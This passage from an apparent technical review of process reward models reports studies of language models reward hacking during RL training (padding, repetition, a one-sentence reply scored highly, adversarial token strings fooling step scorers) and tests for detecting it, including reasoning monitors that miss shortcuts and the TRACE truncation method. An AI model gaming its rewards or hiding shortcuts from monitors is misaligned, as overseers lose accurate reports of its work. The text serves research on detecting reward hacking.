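The mixture scored highest with all three models, but the large gain in the middle row comes almost entirely from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 questions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged about 46% and each of the alternatives about 45%. The gains of two to three points with the other models are probably closer to the real effect. The "PRM only" figures come from versions saved before the exploit took over, so they also depend on stopping training in time. Speed is a more solid advantage, since training with the PRM needed only about 30% of the steps to match the accuracy of training on verified answers alone.

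Training on the combined reward can still collapse if the PRM has too much weight. This happened at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards. A few steps earlier, long and highly repetitive solutions had begun to reach the right answer, so they earned the outcome reward. The researchers tried giving repetitive solutions a reward of 0, but the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which their repetition measure didn't detect.

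### Paying for the answer only if every step is right

A stricter way to combine the two rewards is to withhold the outcome reward whenever any step is wrong. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, compared this rule with a weighted average. They generated word problems from graphs of arithmetic operations, so a program could check each step of a solution against the graph. They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch, then trained them further with GRPO.

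The weighted average is

R = αR_out + (1 − α)R_pv

R_out is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. R_pv is the share of the problem's required steps that the model got right, so repeating a step doesn't increase it. Under the strict rule, the reward is R_out if R_pv is 1, and 0 otherwise.

In the egg problem, the solution with the false subtraction gets two of the three required values right (48 and 7, but not 43). With α = 0.2, it earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/3 ≈ 0.73, compared with 1 for a flawless solution. Under the strict rule, the flawed solution earns 0.

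A weighted average can rank policies in the wrong order. A model that always writes the flawed egg solution averages 0.73, while one that writes a flawless solution 70% of the time and scores 0 otherwise averages 0.7. The strict rule doesn't have this problem, because its average is the share of attempts that are flawless. But it gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that never produces a flawless solution learns nothing from it.

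Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested on problems with 15 to 20. They counted a problem as solved only if the answer and all the required steps were right. Process verification raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 4–5%. The mixture with α = 0.2 gave the best balance between right answers and sound steps, and the strict rule also improved results substantially. Reasoning errors such as missing or wrongly connected steps became less common.

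This is good evidence that step checks can reduce the number of right answers reached by wrong steps, because the final measure covers the steps as well as the answers. However, the case is very favourable. The program has access to every required step and makes far fewer mistakes than a trained PRM would on ordinary text.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if all its sampled attempts get the same reward. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, the probability that eight attempts all fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only for these questions. If some attempts succeed and others fail, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO, without the PRM.

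This method uses step scores only when no answer is right, so a PRM's mistakes can't outweigh a verified success. It is the reverse of giving step scores only to right answers.

When all attempts fail, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later scores in the attempt. Training then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides the result by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the averages below are over the six benchmarks in their comparison.

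| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, right answers only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, right answers only | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The product of the scores would have ranked the padded example correctly, but training on it alone did great harm. With the gate, the product did almost as well as VeriGate, so the gate seems to matter more than the formula for the step scores. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20%, which is an average of the relative gains on each benchmark. VeriGate gained 3.0 percentage points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it gained 1.6 points over GRPO.

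The step scores helped more on problems the model could not solve. In another experiment, the researchers trained only on 2,969 problems that the small model had failed on every attempt. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 24.7% with VeriGate and 14.9% with GRPO.

VeriGate's sums can still reward padding inside a failed group. Suppose the group contains the padded wrong solution and a short wrong one whose two steps score 0.9 and 0.1. The first step of the padded solution gets a sum of 5.5 and the first step of the short one gets 1.0, while the average sum over all nine steps is 2.3. Training then makes the first restatement more likely and both steps of the short solution less likely.

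Agrawal and colleagues prove that the updates don't change if every sum in a group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. But a PRM that scores every step 0.1 too high raises the sums unequally, by 0.7 at the first of seven steps and only 0.1 at the last, so the proof doesn't rule out padding.

To check whether the model was exploiting its PRM, the researchers also scored its solutions with a second PRM. The PRM used in training gave the product method's solutions an average score of 0.51 and VeriGate's 0.20. The second PRM gave them 0.03 and 0.14, respectively. The product method had evidently learned the quirks of the PRM it was trained with. It is harder to judge whether VeriGate's reasoning was sound, because under 2% of the answers were right with either method and the second PRM, the Math-Shepherd model, misses many errors.

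They also tried a fixed mixture without the gate, in which a right answer added a bonus to every step. Larger bonuses brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy, possibly because the total bonus grows with the number of steps, so a right answer in ten steps earns the bonus ten times.

### Milestones with a fixed ceiling

A designer who knows the solution can limit the reward for partial progress. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* for a single competition problem, which is to count the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117.

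A language model with 32 billion parameters checked each finished attempt for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the pair (0, 0), which a solver would otherwise count twice. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with more for later ones to reward continuing after an easy start.

The final answer can override these scores. An answer of 117 earns 1 regardless of which milestones the attempt reached, and an answer of 118, which comes from forgetting the double count, earns 0.6. An attempt that keeps repeating steps without reaching 117 loses 0.3, and one without a properly marked final answer loses 0.5. The total can't fall below 0.

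Each milestone counts only once and all five add up to 0.6, so repeating them can't earn as much as the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of correct attempts rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the right answer was rewarded, and to 92.2% when the milestones were rewarded too. After extra training that suppressed the right answer, the model stayed at 0% under both rewards, although the milestone reward raised its partial scores.

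Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem, so their result is evidence that milestones can lead a model to a rare solution, not that the model learned a general skill. The override also makes the final check as weak as any answer check, because a model that wrote only 117 would earn the full reward. Clay and colleagues did find new and valid reasoning among the trained model's solutions, but the reward did not require it.

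### Which rules fit Q-learning

None of these experiments used Q-learning. Most used PPO, GRPO or a similar policy-gradient method, which can give an attempt any score once it is complete. Q-learning has to calculate the value of each step from a reward and the value of the next state, so it can't use every rule for combining step scores with the outcome reward.

Summing step scores fits Q-learning directly, because the usual target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) already adds up rewards. The padding problem therefore also occurs in Q-learning, because extra steps can increase the total. This is why circling was the best policy when every valid step earned a reward.

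Clip also works with Q-learning, because it only changes the reward for each step. If an exact checker scores legal moves 1 and illegal moves 0, and η is 1, Clip gives 0 for a legal move and −1 for an illegal one. Adding a reward of 1 for reaching the target gives the process reward that Wang and colleagues used to repair Q-learning in path planning. Clipped PRM scores are in effect a learned, less reliable version of this reward.

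Taking logarithms turns a product of step scores into a sum, which Q-learning can use. Q-learning can't use Delta as it stands, because the reward for a step includes the score of the next step, which the agent hasn't chosen yet. Giving each difference one step later would solve that, but for every step after the first, the rule would then be potential-based shaping, which can't change which step is best.

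The minimum needs a different update. The lowest score from a step onwards is either the step's own score or the lowest score after it, so the target becomes

Q(s,a) ← min(r, max Q(s′,a′))

At the last step, the target is r alone. (With a learning rate below 1, the old value moves only part of the way.)

This rule would also separate the moves in the four-node graph, where the edges are A→B, B→T and A→D. Legal moves score 1, illegal moves score 0, and all values start at zero. The final move B→T gets 1, and A→B gets min(1, 1) = 1. The illegal jump D→B gets min(0, 1) = 0. Every move out of D is illegal, so A→D gets min(1, 0) = 0. Computing these values requires no record of the path so far, because each score depends only on the move's two nodes.

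High starting values remain a problem. If two dead-end nodes had edges to each other and their values started at 5, the first update would cut both values to 1, where they would stay. Going back and forth between them would then have the same value as reaching the target. Discounting the next value would fix this, as it does for sums.

The update can also overestimate a step's value when later scores are uncertain. Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the second scores 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second step's Q-value settles at 0.5, so the first step's Q-value is min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. But the lowest score in the attempt is 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 0.25.

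Researchers have met the same difficulty with the opposite goal, maximising the highest reward in an attempt. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changed the Q-learning update for this goal and tested it on a small grid with gold mines. Ordinary Q-learning took the bottom route, which had the largest total, while the changed version took the top route, which had the single richest mine, worth 9. So the agent learns a different goal if the update changes.

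In tasks that involve chance, the agent needs to know the best reward so far. *To the Max* (2024) adds this running maximum to the state and proves that the resulting update converges to the correct values when γ is below 1. According to *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier adaptation of Q-learning to the maximum left the state unchanged and had no guarantee of convergence. A running minimum would serve the same purpose for step scores.

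Gates that depend on the final answer cause more trouble. The strict rule of Zhang, Neubig and Yue rewards the answer only if every step is right. The outcome reward in the path-planning task follows the same rule, rewarding arrival only if every move was legal. The rule worked with policy gradients in both studies, but Q-learning collapsed under it because its Q-values left out the path so far. Replacing step penalties with a strict gate at the end, in the hope of a more reliable reward, can therefore bring back the original fault.

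VeriGate's gate depends on the results of the other attempts in the group, which the state in a single attempt can't include. At a success rate of 5%, the other seven attempts all fail about 70% of the time, so a failed attempt usually gets step scores. At a success rate of 30%, they all fail about 8% of the time. The same steps would therefore earn different rewards as the agent improved, and Q-values learned early in training would become outdated.

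If the gate depends only on the attempt itself, the missing information can be added to the agent's state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for serving food only if it washed its hands beforehand. The paper's algorithms use recorded attempts to infer what the agent has to remember and add it to the state, so the designer doesn't have to know the rule in advance.

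How much the agent has to remember depends on the gate. A strict gate needs only the "valid" or "broken" flag. With a running minimum, the agent stores one of eleven values if the designer rounds scores to the nearest tenth. A gate that rewards only right answers, with the sum of their step scores, needs a running total, which can grow for as long as the attempt continues. *Reward Machines* notes that a reward machine can't express rewards that depend on unlimited counting.

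## Testing whether the exploit is gone

Exploits raise the training reward, so a rising reward doesn't show that an exploit is gone. A useful test compares the reward with a measure that training doesn't optimise. Starting these tests before training saves the most work, because fixing a flaw in the step scorer then doesn't require repeating a long run.

### Attacking the step scorer before training

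If the scorer is a rule, the designer can test it on steps whose validity is already known. A graph with 100 nodes has only 10,000 possible moves, so a program can check the rule's output for every move against a separate copy of the graph. The rule passes only if every output matches, since one wrongly accepted jump can be enough for an exploit.

A PRM accepts any text, so a tester can try only a sample. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open PRMs for mathematics in three ways. They first had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, and measured how much each edit changed the PRM's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score should barely change for the four edits that keep the meaning, and should drop sharply for the four that insert an error or make the solution no longer match its question.

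| Edit | Average change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Average change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
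| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs pass on the first four edits and fail on at least some of the others. Qwen's average score change of −0.78 for unfounded assumptions is still a concern, because the individual changes clustered near −1 and near 0. If every change had been exactly −1 or 0, Qwen would have missed 22% of the unfounded assumptions, and training would reinforce those. The result for swapped questions is hard to interpret because Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as the PRM that reliably detects the swap, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

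In the second test, they searched for a string of tokens that would raise the PRM's score for flawed solutions. They used the PRM's gradients to fit the string to eight flawed solutions from AIME 2024, then added the same string to eight flawed solutions from AIME 2025. These are the average scores with a string of 100 tokens.

| PRM | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
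|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The small Skywork model clearly failed the test. The string that raised its scores was mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and it worked almost as well on solutions not used in the search. The attack mostly failed on the larger Skywork model, and the string lowered Qwen's scores. But the sample was only sixteen solutions, and a different kind of search might still find a string that works on these models.

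In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, which had resisted the token search, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It contains no mistake, so a PRM trained to find mistakes scores it highly, much as PURE's PRM did with "Thank you".

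To find out what the model had learned from the Skywork reward, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after, and 0.472 once the solutions were rephrased. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording alone. They attribute the other 57% to content, but few of the model's answers to the training problems were right, so this doesn't show that its reasoning improved.

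This trial was hard to pass because a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve hardly any AIME problems, so training had very few good solutions to reinforce. A fairer trial would use problems that the starting model sometimes solves. The PRM passes if the scores it gives and the share of correct answers rise together, and if rephrasing the trained model's solutions barely changes their scores.

### Comparing reward with success during training

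During the main run, the designer can plot the step reward and the success rate on tasks held out from training at regular intervals. If the reward keeps climbing while success levels off, the agent may have reached its limit. If success falls instead, the agent is probably exploiting the step reward.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports a clear example of reward hacking against a process reward model (PRM). The agent, a 3-billion-parameter language model, played ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM estimated the agent's chance of success after each action. The agent was trained with online DPO, which learns from pairs of responses that the PRM has ranked, rather than with Q-learning. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's reward on validation tasks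 kept rising.

Measuring success takes a lot of resources in many tasks, so Choudhury looked for a warning sign that didn't require it. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data and watched for disagreement, but this didn't work because all the PRMs' scores went up. The PRMs probably had the same weaknesses because they had learned from parts of the same dataset. Agreement among PRMs therefore isn't yet enough to show that the exploit is gone. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses, which might do better, but they didn't test it.

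Pausing to train a new PRM on fresh attempts by the current agent did help. Over three such rounds, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and finally 88.1%.

The success curve needs enough test tasks. With 140 tasks, a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a 3-point drop could easily be chance. With 3,500 tasks, the margin is a little over 1 point.

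The designer also has to measure often enough. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to answer questions by searching a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The model had four search commands and up to five turns to use them. A quarter of the reward depended on the answer, half on using a variety of commands, and the last quarter on the share of searches that returned an entity the model then quoted in its answer.

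Sun and Kazakov tested the model every 50 steps on 3,531 questions. In the table, a grounded answer is a correct answer that also appeared in a search result.

| Training step | Right answers | Grounded answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4% | 3.8% | 3.0 |
| 250 | 39.5% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

The reward worked as intended for 250 steps, then the model collapsed between one test and the next. With all four random seeds, performance peaked at step 200 or 250, and no answers were exactly right by step 300. On a looser measure, 12.1% of the answers at step 300 still contained the right one, down from 46.1%. A designer who tested only every 300 steps would have missed the best version of the model.

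Saving the version with the highest reward would have been worse, because the total reward peaked at step 300, after the collapse. Plotting each part of the reward separately would have exposed the problem, because the answer reward fell from 0.41 to almost zero while the rewards for search variety and quoted results briefly rose.

Sun and Kazakov think the model found a shortcut in the last part of the reward. That part is worth 1/3 if the model makes three searches and quotes an entity from one of them, but 1 if it makes one search, copies any entity from the result and stops. They tested this explanation by withholding that part until the model had made two different searches that returned something. The collapse then didn't occur with any of three seeds, although these runs lasted only until steps 300, 350 and 400. Replacing empty search results with helpful error messages didn't prevent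 the collapse with either of two seeds. Together, these results make the explanation fairly convincing.

The best checkpoint was originally chosen using the test questions, which can make its accuracy look higher than it is. Choosing again with only 800 of those questions still selected step 250, and its accuracy on the other 2,731 was almost the same as before.

### Length, step count and repetition

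Changes in text length and step count can be warning signs, and both are easy to record. They should be plotted as separate curves because some exploits change only one of them.

| Change during training | Likely exploit |
|---|---|
| More steps and more text, with no more success | Padding |
| Fewer steps but about as much text | Merging steps so that the PRM scores them as one |
| Fewer steps and much less text | Empty replies, or skipping the work |
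| More repeated steps, or more returns to the same node | Collecting the same reward again |

These changes are reasons to read a sample of attempts, but none of them proves that there is an exploit. A model may also take more steps because it has learned a harder method, or fewer because it has stopped making detours. In the knowledge-graph runs, the number of searches stayed at 3.0 through the last test before the collapse, so it could be used to identify the failure but not to predict it.

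Normal reasoning length doesn't show that the exploit is gone either. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained some models on tasks with a deliberate loophole and others on the same tasks without it. The length of the written reasoning changed similarly in both groups, as did the distance from the starting model, another quantity that engineers often monitor.

### Checking validity after training

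After training, the designer needs to measure how often the agent takes invalid steps on problems it wasn't trained on. The test should use a different checker from the one that supplied the reward, because an agent that has learned to exploit a checker's mistakes will exploit them again in the test.

Wang and colleagues' path-planning experiment partly meets this standard. It tests the model on whole paths between start-target pairs that the model has never practised. But the reward and the test use the same list of edges. If the list wrongly included an edge, the model could use that edge and still pass. In Blocksworld, a tester could avoid this problem by running each plan in a simulator with its own rules for moving blocks.

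For written solutions, the checker might be a second PRM, a panel of language models or, for a smaller sample, people. The tester can correct for the checker's known errors with the formula

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of invalid attempts caught − false-alarm rate)

The panel in the wrong-method study by Ren and colleagues caught 61% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. If a panel with those error rates flags 25% of the trained model's solutions, the estimated share that use shortcuts is (25 − 17)/(61 − 17), or about 18%. If it flags 17%, the estimate is zero. The error rates may differ for a newly trained model, whose solutions can look different, so people should also label some of the new solutions.

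The model passes if the rate of invalid steps among its successful attempts is close to zero and clearly below the rate for a model trained on outcomes alone. The number of attempts limits how strong this conclusion can be. If a tester finds no invalid attempt among 300, the true rate could still be about 1%.

The whole training run also needs repeating with different random seeds, because an agent may discover an exploit in one run and miss it in the next. If an exploit appears in 30% of runs, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, and four runs will all miss it 24% of the time. It takes nine runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Most teams can't afford to train a large model nine times, but they can repeat a smaller version of the experiment.

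Another test is to remove whatever the step reward was meant to teach the agent to use. One of Sun and Kazakov's other rewards gave credit for well-formed searches, relevant searches and consistency between the model's reasoning and its searches. The model got 32.5% of its answers right, but it made one search per question, always with the only command that never returns an empty result. Only one of its 3,531 answers was both right and present in a search result. When they removed the search tool, its success over 16 tries per question was no worse. Two models trained with other rewards lost 11 and 14 percentage points without the tool, so they had been using it.

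A designer who already suspects a particular loophole can use the same approach to test for it directly. Wang, Joshi and colleagues had placed the correct answer in front of each mathematics problem, where it looked like a problem number. They then replaced it with a wrong number. A model that solves the problems should do about as well as before, but the model trained with the loophole failed.

### The gap between valid and invalid actions

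The Q-value comparison that helped find the cause can also serve as a final test. At each state, the tester subtracts the Q-value of the best invalid action from that of the best valid one. If the result is positive, the agent ranks a valid action highest. If it is negative, the agent ranks an invalid action highest, and zero means a tie.

Here are the gaps for the four-node graph with edges A→B, B→T and A→D, calculated from the values in earlier sections. The last column is for a process reward that wrongly counts A→T as an edge. Node D is missing because it has no valid moves.

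| Node | Outcome reward only | Process reward | Process reward with a false edge A→T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

With the outcome reward alone, the best invalid move at A is to stay on A, which is worth as much as the correct move to B. These figures assume a fixed 60% share of valid arrivals from B. If that share is instead calculated from the collapsed agent's behaviour, the value of B→T falls to about 0.08 and the gap at B becomes −0.52.

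The last column shows why the tester should look at the smallest gaps as well as the average. The agent is as likely to cheat at A as to take the correct route, even though the average is 0.5. The tester also has to classify the moves with the true edges, because the reward's own list would count A→T as valid and make the gap at A appear to be 1.

With a gap of 1, the agent still ranks the two moves correctly as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.5. Discounting shrinks the correct gap, to only 0.387 in the earlier ten-step example with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1.

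The tester needs the raw values, because rescaling them can make a gap of 0.01 look as large as a gap of 1. Wang and colleagues rescaled the values for their plot.

Nobody can list every invalid next step for a language model that learns Q-values, but a tester could collect partial solutions, write one valid and one invalid continuation for each, and compare their Q-values. If a step takes several tokens, the tester should compare the Q-values at the first token where the two continuations differ, because later tokens follow different text.

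A wide gap between the Q-values of the best legal move and the illegal moves doesn't rule out every exploit. If the graph also had an edge B→A and every valid step earned a reward, an agent could learn such a gap and still circle forever between A and B. It would pass this test but fail on success rate.

### Shortcuts that leave valid steps on the page

A step reward can score only the steps a model writes down. If a model copies a leaked answer and then writes a sound derivation, every step is valid, so the process reward is as high as it would be for honest work. Written reasoning can fail to show how a model reached its answer, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

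Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed a test for such cases called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It is based on the idea that a model uses a loophole because the loophole is easier than the task. A model that gets its answer from a loophole doesn't need most of the reasoning it writes, so it should be able to earn the reward even when that reasoning is cut off early.

The tester cuts off the written reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately and calculates the average reward at each point. For mathematics, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. Suppose two models earn these average rewards:

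| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Model with a shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Both earn the full reward, and their complete solutions might look equally good. The tester uses the model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning as a threshold and counts anything above it as a shortcut.

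Wang, Joshi and colleagues tried this on models trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. For some of the mathematics models, the answer was disguised as a problem number. For others, the checker accepted any negative number. In the programming tasks, either the prompt contained the solution, with an instruction not to use it, or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". For comparison, a separate language model read the full reasoning and looked for cheating. This monitor had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming.

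The comparison of TRACE with the monitor used F1, which here combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. One set of tests used a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the answer or solution always in the prompt. In mathematics, TRACE came close to a perfect 1.0 and the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only a quarter or half of the mathematics training data had a loophole, TRACE still rose above 0.8 and beat the monitor.

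Reading the solution can fail to reveal an exploit such as the negative-number loophole. The model often wrote ordinary reasoning and only added a minus sign to the final answer, so the monitor had little evidence of the exploit. When forced to answer early, the model gave negative numbers from the start.

TRACE can also help find a loophole that nobody suspected. Wang, Joshi and colleagues sorted solutions into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly pointed to the numbers in front of the questions. Sorting by the monitor's verdicts didn't reveal the numbers.

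The method has several blind spots:

- It needs written reasoning to cut. One small model learned to write no reasoning at all under the "else" loophole, so neither TRACE nor the monitor could assess it.
- If the starting model already uses the loophole, the threshold is too high and the test misses later cases.
- On multiple-choice and other easily guessed questions, a model may not need its written reasoning even when it is honest. A model that habitually writes more than it needs also gets a high score. Testing both versions of the model on clean questions would show how much this inflates the result.
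- A shortcut that takes real work may not stand out. When the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a calculation, the model had to write the calculation out. The monitor was then better able to catch it, so the two methods complement each other.

TRACE also doesn't check whether steps are valid. In the egg problem, a model that writes 48 − 5 = 44 still has to divide by 6, so it may need as much of its reasoning as a model that writes 43. The two would then get similar TRACE scores, and only checking the steps would tell them apart.

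These loopholes were artificial and fairly simple, so the method may do worse on subtler ones. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to delay their shortcuts until the end of the reasoning. They haven't tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to keep at least one test out of the reward.
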